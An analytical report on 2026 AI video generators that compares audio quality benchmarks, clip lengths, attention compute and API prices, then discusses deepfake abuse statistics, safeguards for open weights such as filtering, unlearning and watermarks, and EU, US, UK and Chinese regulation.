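All three joint systems had clearer speech than any of the chains. The scores come from DNSMOS, a neural network that predicts how people would rate the quality of recorded speech on a scale from 1 to 5:

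| Video model | Native audio | With MMAudio | With ThinkSound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 2.55 | – | – |
| Wan 2.5 | 2.40 | – | – |
| Sora 2 | 2.37 | – | – |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | – | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Seedance 1.0 Lite | – | 2.20 | 2.01 |
| Wan 2.2 | – | 2.02 | 1.88 |

The joint systems averaged 2.44 on DNSMOS and the chains 2.06. Even the best scores are low, but the speech wasn't necessarily hard to understand. Researchers developed DNSMOS to evaluate noise-removal software, so rain or music that the prompt asked for probably lowers a clip's score. DNSMOS also doesn't measure whether the words are right, so a clear voice speaking nonsense or the wrong language could score well.

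The choice of sound model also affected the scores considerably. MMAudio beat ThinkSound by 0.13 to 0.19 points on each of the three video models, about the same as the 0.15-point gap between the best chain and the weakest joint system. Both are general-purpose sound models. *VABench* suggests adding specialised voice models to the chains, and a fair test for dialogue would include a chain with a good speech generator and a tool that adjusts the lips afterwards.

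Joint generation did less well on some other measures. Kling with MMAudio beat Sora 2 on how well the sound matched the prompt and on how well it matched the picture. Joint generation should have its greatest advantage in matching sound to picture, so the second result is evidence that joint models don't always synchronise better.

*VABench* also had an AI model, Qwen2.5-Omni, rate each clip's artistry, and concluded that the joint systems led overall. The scores hardly support this. In text-to-video, Kling scored highest, at 3.844 with either sound model. Replacing the soundtrack changed the other two video models' scores by at most 0.021 points, so the judge seems to have rated mainly the picture. In image-to-video, all nine systems scored between 3.93 and 3.98, with Sora 2 and Wan 2.5 at the bottom.

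Human sounds, including speech, were the hardest category for every system, while music scored high on most measures. The joint systems also took the top three places for picture quality in every category. *VABench* suggests that learning sound helps a model generate better pictures, which is plausible because the sound of a collision carries information about weight and material. But the comparison can't show this, because the joint systems came from different model generations and Seedance 1.0 Lite, as its name indicates, was a lighter version. To test the idea, a developer would have to train the same network on the same videos with and without their sound.

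A simpler experiment could isolate the quality of the soundtrack by keeping the picture identical. Researchers could remove the sound from Veo 3's clips, generate new soundtracks with MMAudio, and ask people whether they prefer the original or the new version.

Some failures had little to do with synchronisation. *VABench* asked Veo 3, Sora 2 and Wan 2.5 for a coast with waves in the left channel and seagulls in the right, and none of them managed it. Veo 3 shifted the overall sound between the sides without separating the waves from the gulls, Sora 2 produced two nearly identical channels, and Wan 2.5's channels had a correlation of 0.9998, which is effectively mono. Sora 2 did better with a prompt for two whispering voices that alternate between left and right, so it had some ability to separate sounds by channel.

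H3's stereo output is guaranteed, but the two channels can contain the same sound. Showing that H3 places sounds where they belong would take a test like the one with the seagulls.

*VABench* also examined a few clips for basic physics. In a night scene with lightning, Veo 3, Wan 2.5 and Kling chained with MMAudio all produced thunder at a plausible time relative to the flashes. For an aeroplane flying past, Veo 3 produced the clearest fall in pitch, although the researchers found Sora 2's subtler version more natural for a distant plane. These are single examples, so they don't show how often the models produce such effects.

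All of these systems date from 2025, and each of the three silent models had a successor with sound by early 2026. The Video Arena boards are more current, but evaluators cast a single vote for picture and sound together. So the best available clue to a model's sound quality is how its lead or deficit changes between the boards with and without audio.

Seedance 2.0 seems to have gained the most from its sound. In June, HappyHorse 1.0 led it by 84 points in silent text-to-video, enough to win 62% of votes between them, but the two were tied with audio. ByteDance listed audio distortion among Seedance 2.0's weaknesses, so evaluators may have preferred its sound without finding it flawless.

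Lightricks' models show a similar change from one version to the next. LTX-2.3 Fast was 9 points behind its predecessor, LTX-2 Pro from the previous October, without audio, but 72 points ahead with audio. These voters apparently saw very little improvement in the picture, and most of the progress was in the sound.

H3's sound appears to be about as competitive as its picture. In August it held the same rank on the image-to-video boards with and without audio, and in October its ranks on the two text-to-video boards were only two places apart. All these comparisons are rough because the boards use different prompts and have partly different voters.

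## Clip length and price

gen-ai.news reported that standard clips had grown to between 15 and 30 seconds. Those figures match the longest clip that most of the leading models can make in a single generation. Everyday requests are often much shorter: Cloudflare's *Vidu Q3 Pro*, a page for programmers, has sample code that requests five seconds from a model that can make 16. Finished videos can be much longer, because users extend clips or join them together. And the Video Arena's evaluators see only ten seconds, whatever the model's limit.

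### The longest single generation

*One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (ByteDance, 2026) announced on 31 July that Seedance 2.5 could make 30 seconds of video in one pass, twice as much as Seedance 2.0. *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出* (杨, 2026) reports the same limit for Kuaishou's Kling 4.0, which launched on 15 October. Vercel (*Wan v3.0 Video Prime*) and EmpirioLabs (*Wan 3.0 API*), which sell access to Alibaba's Wan 3.0, also give its maximum as 30 seconds.

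Google introduced 15-second clips on 5 November, eight days before MarkTechPost published its ranking (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). The older Veo 3.1 makes clips of 4, 6 or 8 seconds, and only the 8-second ones can be 1080p or 4K, according to Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*.

| Model | Release | Seconds in one generation |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | July 2026 | up to 30 |
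| Wan 3.0 | August 2026 | 2 to 30 |
| Kling 4.0 | October 2026 | up to 30 |
| Vidu Q3 Pro | January 2026 | up to 16 |
| MiniMax H3 | July 2026 | 4 to 15 |
| Seedance 2.0 | March 2026 | 4 to 15 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | November 2026 | up to 15 |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | August 2026 | up to 10 |
| Veo 3.1 | January 2026 | 4, 6 or 8 |

The limits cluster at 15 and 30 seconds, with almost nothing in between. Alibaba Cloud's *Wan text-to-video API reference* already listed 15-second clips for earlier Wan models in January. The main change during 2026 was the arrival of 30-second clips, and all three models in the table that can make them are closed. H3, the open model in the top three, is limited to 15 seconds.

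Some prominent models fell outside the reported range. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, which was fourth on the October image-to-video board, had a limit of ten seconds, and Veo 3.1 is still limited to eight. Runway's Gen-4.5, which led text-to-video a year earlier, also has a ten-second limit.

Wan 3.0's 30-second limit includes any reference video the user supplies, according to EmpirioLabs. Someone who supplies ten seconds of footage can get at most 20 seconds back and pays for all 30.

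In September, Botmonster Tech's *Best AI video tools 2026* (2026) said that AI video still came "about five seconds at a time". This was roughly right for people who don't pay, but out of date for the leading paid models, since Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0 were already making 30-second clips. The article is mainly about free plans, and lists a maximum of five seconds for Runway, Pika and Kling and eight for Veo. Its example of an open model is the old Wan 2.2, also at five seconds.

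### Seconds 11 to 30

The Arena ranking provides no direct evidence about the last 20 seconds of a 30-second clip, or the last five seconds of H3's longest clips. It is also imperfect evidence about the first ten seconds of a long clip, because a model may pace the action differently in a ten-second clip than in a 30-second one.

Some of the Arena's prompts test skills that matter in longer videos, such as showing a person disappear behind an object and come back, or keeping a character looking the same across several shots. A model that fails at these within ten seconds will probably also fail over 30. Success is less informative, because a small change in a face may be invisible after ten seconds but obvious after 30.

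Artificial Analysis also used to include nine prompts for extending a scene on its editing board. It removed them in version 1.2 because extending a scene adds new footage instead of editing the old. The distinction is reasonable, but the removal left the Arena without a test of scene extension.

A leaderboard for long clips would be easy to design. Seedance 2.5, Wan 3.0 and Kling 4.0 could each generate 30-second clips from the same prompts, and evaluators would have to watch to the end before voting. H3 could take part by extending a 15-second clip once. Collecting votes would take about three times as long, which is probably one reason the Arena limits clips to ten seconds.

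### Why long clips take so much computing

A longer clip has more tokens. H3 uses about 73,000 for a ten-second clip, so a 15-second clip takes about 109,000. If H3 could make a 30-second clip, it would use about 218,000.

Most of the network's work grows in proportion to this number, but full attention, which compares every token with every other, grows with its square:

(30 / 15)² = 4

At each step of generation, every attention layer makes about 12 billion comparisons for a 15-second H3 clip and would make about 47 billion for a 30-second one.

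How much this adds to the total computation depends on attention's share of it. H3's network has 52 blocks, according to vLLM, and uses about 20 billion parameters during generation. If the blocks have the usual Transformer proportions, attention takes as much computation as everything else combined at roughly 34,000 tokens, or less than five seconds of video. At 15 seconds it would take about three times as much as everything else, and doubling the length to 30 seconds would multiply the total by about 3.5.

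One user's timings give a rough check on the estimate above. In *how much better is the cloud version of h3?*, BrokeAmerican reported that an RTX 4090 took 15 minutes to make a 15-second clip at 0.6 megapixels and 8 minutes to make an 11-second clip at 0.5 megapixels. The longer clip had about 64% more tokens and took 88% more time, so the time grew faster than the number of tokens but more slowly than the estimate predicts. Two rounded timings can't establish a scaling law, and some of the time presumably went into loading the model, which takes equally long for any clip.

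Most services charge API customers a flat rate per second, so their prices don't reflect this growth. A 30-second clip costs twice as much as a 15-second one. Either the sellers earn less per second on long clips, or their models avoid full attention.

### Ways to make longer clips

Sparse attention avoids full attention by keeping only some of the comparisons between tokens, and the saving depends on how the model chooses them. If it keeps one in five, attention takes a fifth of the computation at any length, but the computation still quadruples when the clip length doubles. If it compares each token with a fixed number of others, the computation only doubles. The risk is that the model skips the comparisons that connect a face at second 2 with the same face at second 28.

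Another approach is to generate the video in chunks, each of which continues the one before. Veo 3.1 does this when a user extends a clip. According to the website rgb.ir, it can add seven seconds to an eight-second clip up to 20 times, for a total of 148 seconds. If each extension takes as much attention computation as the original clip, the full video takes 21 times as much as that clip. Generating all 148 seconds in one pass with full attention would take about 340 times as much as the original clip.

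The drawback of this saving is that the model can't use most of the earlier footage. Veo continues from only the last second of the existing video, and Google warns that it can't continue a voice effectively if nobody speaks in that second. It should also have trouble with anything that is out of view during that second. If a character walks behind a wall two seconds before the end of a chunk, the model has no information about their coat when it generates the next chunk, unless the prompt or a reference image supplies it. Extended Veo videos are also limited to 720p.

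Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash extends a clip in ten-second steps to a maximum of 40 seconds, using up to ten seconds of earlier video as context (Google, *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*). More context should make characters and places more consistent, but it also makes each step more expensive.

Errors also accumulate across chunks, because each chunk continues from the end of the previous one, including any mistakes. If a red jacket has turned slightly orange by the end of the first chunk, the second starts with an orange jacket and may shift the colour further. After several chunks, the colours, the room or the face can be quite different from the original, even if every transition looks smooth.

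Films rarely hold a single shot for 30 seconds, so many users want a sequence of shots with the same people in them. Alibaba Cloud lists generating several shots in one pass as a feature of Wan 2.6, and ByteDance lists it for Seedance 2.5. Generating the shots together doesn't save computing, but they can share information while the model generates them, which separate clips can't do. Cuts also make drift harder to notice, since viewers expect the background to change. A 30-second clip made of six shots is therefore weaker evidence of consistency than a single 30-second take.

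### How well long clips hold together

Most of the evidence on 30-second clips comes from developers and from creators who show a few examples. ByteDance says the main subject in Seedance 2.5 stays stable across multiple cuts, but supports this with selected videos rather than measurements. It admits to problems with the physics of complex movements and with scenes in which several subjects interact. Both problems are likely to get worse in longer clips, which leave more time for errors.

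*可灵4.0深夜上线，支持30秒一镜到底，熟悉的可灵回来了* (数字生命卡兹克, 2026) describes a creator's tests of Kling 4.0 on the night it came out. In one clip, a gang chases a man through a city while the camera follows without a cut. The man knocks over a fruit stall and falls on a cardboard box, which collapses under him. Another clip is a 30-second circus scene made from text alone, with a fast dive through a narrow curtain, a flock of doves and a sudden change to slow motion. The reviewer liked both and considered 30 seconds close to a complete scene.

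These difficult scenes show that Kling 4.0 can sometimes keep a long take coherent, but not how often. The reviewer spent tens of thousands of credits that night and wrote that randomness is a permanent issue with AI video. A useful test would run a fixed set of prompts, keep every result, and compare each character's face in the first and last seconds.

### What the leaders charge

The top seven models on the October image-to-video board were nearly tied in the votes, but the most expensive cost 13 times as much per minute as the cheapest, according to prices from Artificial Analysis.

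| Model | Score | Price per minute | Price of ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 (768p) | 1140 | $4.80 | $0.80 |
| FLUX 3 Max (720p) | 1138 | $2.55 | $0.43 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 1138 | $34.12 | $5.69 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1132 | $9.12 | $1.52 |
| Wan 3.0 | 1127 | $12.00 | $2.00 |
| MiniMax H3 Max | 1125 | $5.76 | $0.96 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1121 | $22.45 | $3.74 |

At these rates, the longest H3 clip, 15 seconds, costs $1.20. Thirty seconds of video costs $6.00 with Wan 3.0 and about $17 with Seedance 2.5. Two H3 clips joined would cover the same 30 seconds for $2.40, but the user would have to make the second match the first.

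Higher-priced models in this group did not score higher. The same was true further down the ranking, where the original FLUX 3 cost $17.40 a minute and was 52 points behind FLUX 3 Max.

Much of the difference in price comes from resolution. Artificial Analysis uses the 1080p price where a developer offers one, and a 1080p frame has twice as many pixels as H3's 768p frame. Build Fast with AI's *Best AI Video Models 2026* (2026) lists Wan 3.0 at $0.20 a second for 1080p, which matches the board's $12 a minute, but $0.10 for 720p. In late August, a promotion cut the 720p price to $0.07, slightly less than H3's $0.08 at 768p.

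Gemini's price needs the same adjustment. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 generated video at 720p for $0.10 a second and reached 1080p only by upscaling, according to TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video*. ADSLZone's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ya está disponible para todos* (2026) reports that version 1.2 costs $0.07 a second at 720p. H3, Wan 3.0 and Gemini therefore cost about the same at similar resolutions, while FLUX 3 Max is clearly cheaper, at about $0.04 a second.

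After this correction, Seedance 2.5 still costs about 3.5 times as much per pixel as H3, assuming the board's price is for 1080p.

MiniMax's rates make it cheaper to try out several versions of a clip at low resolution first. The August rate card quoted by Atlas Cloud lists $0.08 a second for 768p, $0.13 a second for 2K, and $0.05 a second to upgrade a finished 768p clip to 2K. Making a clip in 768p and upgrading it therefore costs the same as making it in 2K. Someone who makes ten 15-second versions in 768p and upgrades the best one pays $12.75, compared with $19.50 for ten versions in 2K.

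People who run H3 themselves pay for hardware and electricity instead. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, so BrokeAmerican's 15-minute run would use about 0.11 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few cents. At the API price of $1.20 per clip, a $2,000 card would pay for itself after almost 1,700 such clips, or about 17 days of non-stop generation. This slightly overstates the card's savings, because its clips had a lower resolution than the API's.

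### The price of a usable clip

Creators throw many clips away, so a usable clip may cost several times the list price. An October article on 钛媒体 cites an estimate by the brokerage 中银证券 that up to about 90% of Seedance 2.0's clips succeed at the first attempt, compared with an earlier industry average of about 20%. At 90%, a usable 15-second clip from Seedance 2.0 costs $6.24 on average. A usable H3 clip would cost $6.00 if only one in five were usable, leaving H3 with almost no price advantage.

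H3's success rate is probably much higher than 20%. Voters preferred its clips to Seedance 2.0's slightly more than half the time, which would be very surprising if four out of five H3 clips were failures. But the votes don't measure how many clips a professional would accept, and a success rate from a broker's report is a weak basis for a budget.

Long clips make failures more expensive because one bad moment can spoil the whole take. Suppose each five-second stretch independently has a 90% chance of coming out well. A 30-second clip then succeeds 53% of the time. Counting retries, a usable 30-second clip from Seedance 2.5 would cost about $32 on average, while six usable five-second clips would cost about $19, but someone would have to join them and keep the characters consistent. ByteDance lets users edit part of a finished video, so they don't always have to start again.

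### Price cuts and increases

Several developers cut their API prices between mid-June and late October. The table shows Artificial Analysis's prices per minute of 1080p video, taken from its text-to-video board for June and its image-to-video board for October.

| Model | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | $20.16 | $10.08 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni 1080p (Pro) | $16.80 | $8.40 |
| Vidu Q3 Pro | $9.60 | $7.20 |
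| Veo 3.1 Fast | $9.00 | $7.20 |
| Veo 3.1 | $24.00 | $24.00 |
| PixVerse V6 | $6.90 | $6.90 |

Kuaishou made the largest cut, halving the price of both Kling models. It faced pressure on both quality and price. 杨 writes in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0* that Seedance 2.5 had become many creators' first choice, that Alibaba and MiniMax were attracting users with good value, and that Kling's revenue growth had slowed from 300% to 200%.

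When Shengshu, the Chinese company behind Vidu, released Vidu Q4 Preview on 8 October, it advertised an even lower price, a launch offer starting at 0.09 yuan (a little more than one US cent) a second for the cheapest configuration. Regular customers saw little change in price. According to 钛媒体, the API price for image-to-video was 0.6 yuan a second at 720p and 0.75 yuan at 1080p, compared with 0.63 yuan for the previous model, Q3 Pro.

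ByteDance, by contrast, charges 70 yuan per million tokens for Seedance 2.5 at 720p, 52% more than the 46 yuan for Seedance 2.0. The dollar prices on the October board differ by the same percentage. Demand for its best model was high enough that ByteDance evidently saw no need to match MiniMax.

钛媒体 dates the wave of price cuts to H3's low launch price in July. The timing fits, and open weights could add to the pressure because other companies can build cheaper services on the same model. Pika H3 Flex cost $2.10 a minute in late November, while H3 itself stayed at $4.80. But open weights don't guarantee a cheap API. Hyperflow H3, which also appears to be based on H3, cost $9.00, according to Artificial Analysis, and Lightricks raised the price of LTX-2.3 Fast, another open model, from $2.40 in June to $3.60.

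## Safeguards against misuse once weights are released

A company that runs a video model on its own servers can check what users type, what pictures they upload and what the model produces. Once people run the weights on their own machines, these checks become voluntary. The remaining safeguards are the licence, the law and any protections the developer trained into the model.

### Hosted and local controls

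OpenAI tightly controlled its image generator DALL-E 2, released in April 2022. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked prompts that contained explicit content or celebrity names, and scanned the finished pictures. Users had to register with a verified email address, and OpenAI suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got some explicit pictures out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make sexual images of particular people at scale.

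| Control | Hosted service | Weights on a user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of prompts and uploads | The host can require it | Depends on the user |
| Blocks on real faces | The host can require them | Depend on the user |
| Checks on finished clips | The host can require them | Depend on the user |
| Account records and suspension | The host keeps them | None |
| Watermark | The host can add one to every clip | Depends on the user's software |
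| Limits from training | Present | Present, but further training can change them |
| Terms of use | The host can cut off access | The developer can go to court |

Hosted controls also block harmless requests. Leading closed models did not complete some of SuperCLUE's test prompts, partly because of restrictions involving real people.

MiniMax's model card for H3 describes automated moderation of the text, images and videos that users submit, and of the scripts that Context-IR generates from them. The software may block material that looks unlawful, pornographic or infringing, but MiniMax acknowledges that it sometimes blocks acceptable material and misses material it should block. The download includes no content filter.

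MiniMax gives this difference as its reason for offering the API worldwide but not the weights. In its licence answers on Hugging Face, it lists copyright measures and protection against misuse involving minors among the API's safeguards. But the company has no more control over a copy of the weights in Singapore than over one in Berlin, so only legal risk explains why it treats countries differently.

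In the same Hugging Face thread, the creator of an "uncensored" version of Lightricks' LTX-2.3 asked whether the rules would allow a similar version of H3 on a public website with filters for illegal content.

### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a faint pattern in the picture or sound that people don't notice but software can detect. A provenance record is a signed note in the file that identifies the tool that made the clip. A host can add both before the user receives a clip. When H3-Base runs locally, the video carries them only if the user's software adds them. A developer could train the decoder to put a watermark in every clip, but people who modify the model wouldn't have to preserve it.

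A mark is therefore good evidence that a clip came from a particular service, but an unmarked clip may be either a real recording or the output of an open model. This matters in court because some offenders claim that AI generated the genuine evidence against them, a tactic that IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) calls the "deepfake defence". A signed record from the camera that filmed the scene would rebut such a claim much better than a missing watermark.

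### Counts of abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and works to remove online child sexual abuse material, recorded 3,443 AI-generated videos of this kind in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It placed 65% of them in the most severe category under UK law. For videos made without AI, the share was 43%, according to Vigilance Security Magazine.

The rise in video is real, but the figures can't measure it precisely. The IWF counted 8,029 images and videos in 2025, only 14% more than in 2024. Nearly all of the 2024 total was still images, so the number of stills must have fallen by about a third. Either the makers switched to video or the analysts looked in different places. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* acknowledges that the count depends on where its analysts search and what the public reports. Euronews (2026) reported that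 the organisation considers its findings "a partial view" of a much larger amount.

In the first half of 2026, the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, 40% more than the 4,512 it counted in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). This figure covers only still images (InternetUA, *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році*, 2026), so it doesn't show whether the number of videos kept growing at the same rate.

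Children also reported more suspected fakes of themselves. A British service that helps them get sexual images removed received 420 such reports in those six months, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that the reports include pictures altered without AI.

None of these counts shows which model produced the material. The IWF notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, and the timing fits, but closed models also improved a lot that year.

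Fraud is even harder to connect to open models, because victims rarely know which model a criminal used. Even a complete count of losses would therefore show little about the effect of open weights. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues. The case predates all the models in the 2026 rankings, so this kind of fraud was possible without them. H3 can imitate a recorded voice and animate a face in the same clip, which could make such fakes more convincing.

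### The models behind sexual deepfakes

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) provide better evidence about open models in *From Celebrities to Anyone*. They collected posts made from 27 January to 8 March 2026 on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where people request sexual images of real individuals and others make them. They identified 24,105 AI-generated files, including 8,203 videos. To find the source of each video, they used a commercial classifier to predict the most likely model for each of five random frames, then took the majority result.

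The classifier attributed 66.5% of the videos to Alibaba's Wan and 7.3% to Tencent's HunyuanVideo, both of which have open weights. About 60% of the videos showed people who were not celebrities. Most clips were five to eight seconds long.

The board overrepresents open models because it connects people who can't make such images with people who have their own hardware. People who get what they want from a website have less reason to post a request. Wan's two-thirds share on this board could therefore be quite different from its share of all abusive video. The study also ended almost five months before MiniMax released H3's weights.

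Kamachee and colleagues compared ten popular families of open video models by counting search results in online communities. Wan had 40% of the results in three adult communities on Reddit but only 16% in three ordinary ones, so it seems to have had a special appeal for sexual content. On Civitai, a platform for sharing modified models, it accounted for 94% of sexual videos and 91% of ordinary ones, which mainly reflects Wan's general popularity. The counts include lawful adult material, which the researchers use as a stand-in for abuse because they can't measure consent.

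### Safeguards inside the weights

Developers can make an open model less useful for abuse before they release it. Stability AI's image models are the best-documented case. The company trained Stable Diffusion 1 on web images that included sexual material, then filtered it out for version 2. Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 sexual variants of version 1 on Civitai and 186 of version 2. They found 19,015 of the later SDXL, which they believe Stability AI again trained on sexual images.

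The filter's direct effect was smaller than these numbers suggest. Kamachee and colleagues also give the ratio of sexual to ordinary variants, which was 0.49 for version 1 and 0.20 for version 2. That implies about 76,000 ordinary variants of version 1 and 930 of version 2. Ordinary variants therefore fell by a factor of about 80, and sexual ones by a factor of 200. Most of the decline came from people avoiding version 2, though some of them said the filter was the reason. Developers who build an effective filter may therefore drive away much of a model's audience.

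Filtering doesn't always work, either. Alibaba reported in one sentence that it had filtered Wan's training data, and Wan still became the most popular model for making sexual videos. Another approach, unlearning, suppresses an ability after training. Most current unlearning methods are brittle, although one for image models withstood 2,500 steps of further training on sexual content.

Few developers report any work on preventing misuse of released weights. None of the ten in the comparison described testing how their model behaves after someone trains it further for harmful purposes. This test matters most for open weights because modified versions do much of the damage. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply.

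They also recommend running a model as a service for a while to discover misuse before publishing the weights. MiniMax published H3's weights three days after launch, which left very little time for that.

### The case against releasing strong weights

H3 is close to the best closed models and could do more harm than earlier open ones because speech, longer clips and better consistency make its fakes more convincing. For sexual deepfakes, the improvement probably matters less than how easy the tools are to use. Wan was already good enough for thousands of abusive videos on a single board, and victims suffer even though many viewers know the clips are fake. Quality should matter more for impersonation, which fails if the target notices the fake.

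Nobody can enforce controls on downloaded copies, as opponents of release also point out, but closed services don't always enforce controls either. In late December 2025, users of xAI's Grok began making sexualised images of real people with its image-editing feature, at a rate of up to 7,751 an hour according to one analysis. Cui and colleagues cite another estimate of 3 million over 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That averages more than 11,000 an hour, which exceeds the first estimate's maximum, so the two are inconsistent. The first may also include milder pictures than the second. Still, a closed service with weak controls can produce abuse on a far larger scale than a forum of hobbyists, because its users need no hardware or skill.

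MiniMax can't change or restrict copies of H3 on other people's computers, whereas xAI could change Grok for everyone at once. xAI's sister service X restricted some of Grok's images after a public outcry, although Grok continued to make them.

A licence gives the developer some influence over companies, which have assets and customers to lose, but little over anonymous individuals. Five of the ten model families that Kamachee and colleagues compared had licences that prohibited non-consensual sexual images. So did two of the four families they single out as disproportionately popular for sexual content, so the prohibition made no visible difference.

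The argument that release is permanent has the most support. Cui and colleagues examined modified models for sexual content that the board's users shared, and found that 63% had disappeared from their original platform at least once but were still available elsewhere. When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Far too many copies of H3 exist for MiniMax to recall it.

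Kamachee and colleagues argue that restraint is still worthwhile even though Wan is already out and will stay out, because small obstacles deter many people. They cite research on film and music piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, and note that many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. The piracy analogy is imperfect because abusive deepfakes have no legal version that people could buy instead. But it supports the modest claim that safeguards can reduce harm without preventing all of it.

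On this evidence, H3's release probably adds less to sexual abuse than its rank suggests, and possibly more to impersonation. Training safeguards into the weights is easier to justify than withholding the weights, because safeguards could reduce casual misuse while keeping the model available to everyone else.

### What release makes possible

Open weights let outsiders examine a model directly. Unlearning research depends on this access, because researchers who can only send prompts to an API can't test whether a safeguard survives further training. Outsiders have also improved H3, for example by reducing the memory it needs and writing a substitute for its unreleased 2K module.

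Open weights give users independence from a single supplier. When OpenAI closed the Sora 2 API, its customers lost access to the model, but a studio with a copy of H3 can keep using it if MiniMax shuts down its service. Kamachee and colleagues focus on abuse, but they accept that open models can spread power more widely and support safety research, and they don't call for a ban on strong open models.

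Safeguards can also restrict free expression. Generating consensual adult content takes nearly the same abilities as generating abusive content, so any safeguard that removes those abilities affects lawful users. Hosted services usually settle this by refusing all sexual content.

### The laws and whom they reach

| Rule | Developer or host | User |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on "nudification" and AI-made child abuse material, from 2 December 2026 | May not offer a system built for this or lacking reasonable safeguards | Professional users may not use a system for it |
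| EU marking and labelling duties, from 2 August 2026 | Must add machine-readable marks | Professional users must label deepfakes |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Platforms must remove intimate images on request | May not publish them without consent |
| Arkansas Act 827 | The state can sue if reasonable safeguards were missing | Not covered by this provision |
| UK offence on child abuse image generators | May not make or supply one | May not make, adapt or possess one |
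| China's labelling rules | Services must label AI content, and platforms must check for labels | May not maliciously remove labels |

EU lawmakers agreed in May to ban AI "nudifier" apps after the outrage over Grok, as Brussels Signal reported in *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, according to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

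The EU ban covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures, as well as apps designed for abuse, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The first category could include a general video model. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. Both are much easier for a company that hosts its model than for a developer who publishes the weights. The European Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so it may take some time to learn what counts as reasonable for a downloadable model.

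MiniMax can argue that it never put H3's weights on the EU market, because its licence excludes the EU, but it can't argue this for the API. A European company that builds a product on the weights under a separate agreement would have to meet the rules itself. The AI Act's exemption for some open-source systems doesn't cover the rules on banned practices or on marking and labelling.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports research finding that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban took effect. Together the ten had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but these sites are easier to police than individuals with a downloaded model, because the sites have addresses and need visitors. The Commission has asked Apple, Google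 and Meta how they prevent such tools from spreading.

The EU's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers whose systems were on the market before that date had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. H3's API launched two days before the August cut-off, so it would have qualified for the extra time.

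In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to people who publish intimate images and to the platforms that carry them, but it doesn't regulate video models. An April 2025 Arkansas law allows the state's attorney general to sue the developer or provider of image-generation technology used to make a deepfake if the technology lacked "reasonable safeguards".

British law applies to a model on a person's own computer. bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports penalties of up to five years in prison for offences involving AI models designed to generate child abuse material. A general model such as H3 isn't designed for this, but a modified version could be. The UK has also made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. The regulator Ofcom wants to recommend that platforms use software that recognises known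 intimate images, according to Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery*. Such software can stop repeated uploads of an image but won't recognise a new one.

China has regulated synthetic media since January 2023. Services that let users edit faces or voices must verify users' identities and prompt them to get the consent of the person shown. Since September 2025, services have also had to add visible labels and hidden labels in the file's metadata. These duties apply to MiniMax's public services in China, but someone who runs H3 offline has no service provider to carry them out.

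Private use is the hardest to regulate. The AI Act's duties for users don't cover purely personal activity, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies only when someone publishes an image or threatens to. Even where making the clip is a crime, as in Britain, the police usually have to learn about it from something like a victim's report or a shared file.
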